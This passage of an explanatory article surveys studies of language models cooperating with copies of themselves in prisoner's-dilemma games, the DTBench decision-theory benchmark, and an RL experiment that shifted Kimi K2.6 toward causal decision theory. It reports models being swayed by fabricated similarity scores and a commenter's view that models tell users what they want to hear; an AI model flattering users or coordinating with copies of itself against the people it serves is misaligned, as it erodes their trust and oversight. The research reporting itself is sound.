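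Za, Panos and Čuhel reached a similar conclusion in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, using over 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models. A copy is the same model and also makes correlated choices, so they separated the effects of the two. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy, so they weren't simply favoring copies of themselves.

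But models are poor at judging whether a similarity score is meaningful. In another experiment, the prompt described the test behind the score. The tests ranged from moral dilemmas and questions about Newcomb-like problems to random coin tosses and die rolls, and the models cooperated at similar rates regardless of the test. Of the five models, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B recognized that a score based on coin tosses or dice was noise. Even they cooperated about 25 and 67 percent of the time, respectively, when that score was 100 percent. A shared birthday would have swayed them as it did Burger's subjects, and someone who wanted a model to cooperate could just make up a high score.

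Models also overestimated their similarity when they judged it for themselves. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the models' answers differed so much that similarity scores based on agreement led them to defect nearly every time, and they averaged 1.02 points in the dilemma. When each model instead read the other's answers and explanations and chose the score itself, they averaged 1.62. They did better because both players overestimated their similarity. If only one had, the other could have exploited the mistake.

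### Telling models only that they face themselves

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen models without giving them a score. They told each model to maximize its own reward and informed it that the other player was running the same model. The instances couldn't communicate and played only once. The researchers rated the results on a scale where 0 meant the players did as well together as in the game's worst symmetric equilibrium and 1 meant they reached the best possible combined payoff.

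The two most advanced models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, beat the equilibrium in nearly all the two-player games. Luna did less well in the prisoner's dilemma, public goods games and a game in which the players want to make the same choice but disagree about which one, scoring between 0.47 and 0.60. Most of the eleven smaller models scored between 0.2 and 0.65 in the prisoner's dilemma.

These middling scores are weaker evidence of superrationality than they appear. Two players who each tossed a coin in the pie game would average 7 units each, halfway between 5 and 9, and score 0.5 without thinking about copies. A small model that doesn't understand the game may do about as well. The modern models in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* almost always defected without a similarity score, which suggests that stronger models, at least, aren't cooperating by accident. A fair test would give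 the same model the same games but tell it that the other player was unrelated.

Information that they were playing against themselves helped the models least in games where the two instances had to act differently. Several smaller models scored below −0.5 in these games, close to the worst possible result, because both instances tended to make the same choice. Hofstadter's telegram game has the same structure, and his players needed dice to solve it.

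Cooperation is also harder with more players. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* found that similarity scores did much less to produce cooperation in a game with three players. Sinishaw and colleagues had their smaller models play in two teams of two or three. With three actions to choose from, nearly all of them did worse than the equilibrium in nearly every kind of game. (Testing the two most advanced models on teams would have cost too much.)

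Models may also work out for themselves that another player is similar to them. In *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found that agents built on foundation models consistently came to cooperate in simple social dilemmas when they planned optimally. The researchers explain this with a theoretical agent that is uncertain how it makes decisions and predicts its own actions along with everything else. This agent cooperates for evidential reasons, but has to infer *C* by learning whether the other player behaves as it does.

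### A benchmark for decision theory

DTBench, the Decision Theory Benchmark, tests how models reason about such problems and which answers they favor. Epoch AI, an organization that tracks progress in AI, describes it as a set of 537 multiple-choice questions, mostly written by Caspar Oesterheld. The 407 capability questions have objectively correct answers. One might ask what CDT or EDT recommends in some situation, which a reader can work out without accepting either theory. A second expert checked every answer. Random guessing would give a score of 40 percent.

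The other 130 questions ask about attitudes, such as whether the model would take one box in Newcomb's problem. These questions have no agreed answers. The benchmark records whether a response fits EDT, CDT, both or neither.

Models that do well on the capability questions also tend to reject CDT. The correlation is about 0.8 across all models tested, 0.97 among Anthropic's models and 0.55 among OpenAI's. Better reasoners may be more likely to recognize CDT's flaws, or models may have absorbed the preference from LessWrong, where one-boxing is popular, or from the output of other models. Their answers also depend on wording. In one test, Claude Fable took both boxes by default but took only one when told to ignore the consensus among philosophers.

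A model that gives the "EDT" answer may not accept EDT. The benchmark rarely separates EDT from FDT because it doesn't yet test whether models follow a policy after learning how things turned out, as in Parfit's hitchhiker. When asked directly which decision theory is correct, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT 100 times out of 100.

### Training a model against itself

The August 2026 note that explained how *C* varies between instances also reports an attempt to change a model's views. The experimenters used reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 32 dilemmas. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. The prompts described rival fishing boats, market stalls or satellites, and said that the other player was another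 instance of the same model with the same weights. None of them mentioned decision theory or the prisoner's dilemma by name.

For each prompt, the model produced a group of 16 answers. The experimenters scored each answer by its average payoff against the other 15, then reinforced it according to how far it scored above or below the group's average. This method rewards defection even if nearly all the answers in the group cooperate.

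Suppose a group has ten answers to the pie game, of which nine grow and one takes.

1. Each growing answer faces eight that grow and one that takes, so it averages (8 × 9 + 4)/9, or about 8.44.
2. The taking answer faces nine that grow, so it gets 10.
3. The average for the whole group is 8.6.
4. The taking answer is 1.4 above this average and each growing answer is about 0.16 below it, so training makes taking more likely.

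In a group of *n* answers to the pie game, a taking answer scores (*n* + 4)/(*n* − 1) units higher than a growing one, however many of each there are. The gap is about 1.33 units with 16 answers and approaches 1 in a very large group, which is also the margin by which CDT prefers taking. Like CDT, this scoring method compares the two choices while holding the other answers fixed. If every answer in the group makes the same choice, they all get the same score and nothing changes, so the method never compares a group where each answer gets 9 with a group where each gets 5.

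Training changed how Kimi reasoned about the market stalls, where each vendor could hold its price or slash it. Before training, Kimi noticed that slashing dominated, but reasoned at length that an identical vendor would make the same choice, and held its price. After 70 steps, it still noted that the other vendor was identical, but concluded that both would therefore recognize that slashing dominated.

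### What changed in Kimi's answers

After training, Kimi was also 3.4 times as likely to name CDT when asked for the correct decision theory, based on 1,000 samples. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from fitting only EDT to fitting only CDT, while 2 moved the other way. Only three of those 24 questions were about prisoner's dilemmas against copies, so Kimi had learned something more general than defecting against itself. Of the rest, seven involved a predictor, eight involved several parties, three were stag hunts and three were abstract.

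It is less clear that Kimi had formed a settled view. When asked whether cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma was irrational, it answered no all 20 times before training and yes 18 times out of 20 afterward. But when asked whether *LessWrong* recommended irrational behavior in that dilemma, it answered no every time, both before and after training. Merely mentioning the forum seems to have made Kimi return to the arguments for cooperation. One commenter on the note suspected that models often give the answer they expect the user to want, and that people who ask about FDT usually like it.

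The experimenters claim only to have shown that such an effect is possible. They designed their simple environment to produce it with few resources, and think it very unlikely that companies would train models on dilemmas that so directly mirror this one. More ordinary training with several agents might also push models towards CDT. The push would probably be weaker and less consistent, but there could be far more of this training. The experimenters don't know how large the effect would be, and other training might easily override it.

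The result weakens any argument that a decision theory is rational because models believe it. Training gave Kimi no new argument for CDT. It only rewarded some choices more than others, and Kimi's opinions shifted along with its behavior. If such training can make a model favor CDT more, other training could have made models favor EDT or FDT, whether or not either theory is true.

Some commenters thought the method was badly broken because the model's average payoff fell during training. Others replied that this is normal for reinforcement learning. The trained model does better against a fixed opponent: against an old version that still grows, a model that takes gets 10, while one that grows gets 9. The average falls because the opponent is changing too.

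Training would instead favor growing if each answer in a pair received the pair's combined payoff, which is 18 for two growers, 14 for a mixed pair and 10 for two takers. Developers could also make many slightly different versions of a model, have each play against copies of itself, and keep the versions that score highest. Growers would then get 9 and takers 5. Skyrms described similar populations, in which cooperators tend to meet cooperators.
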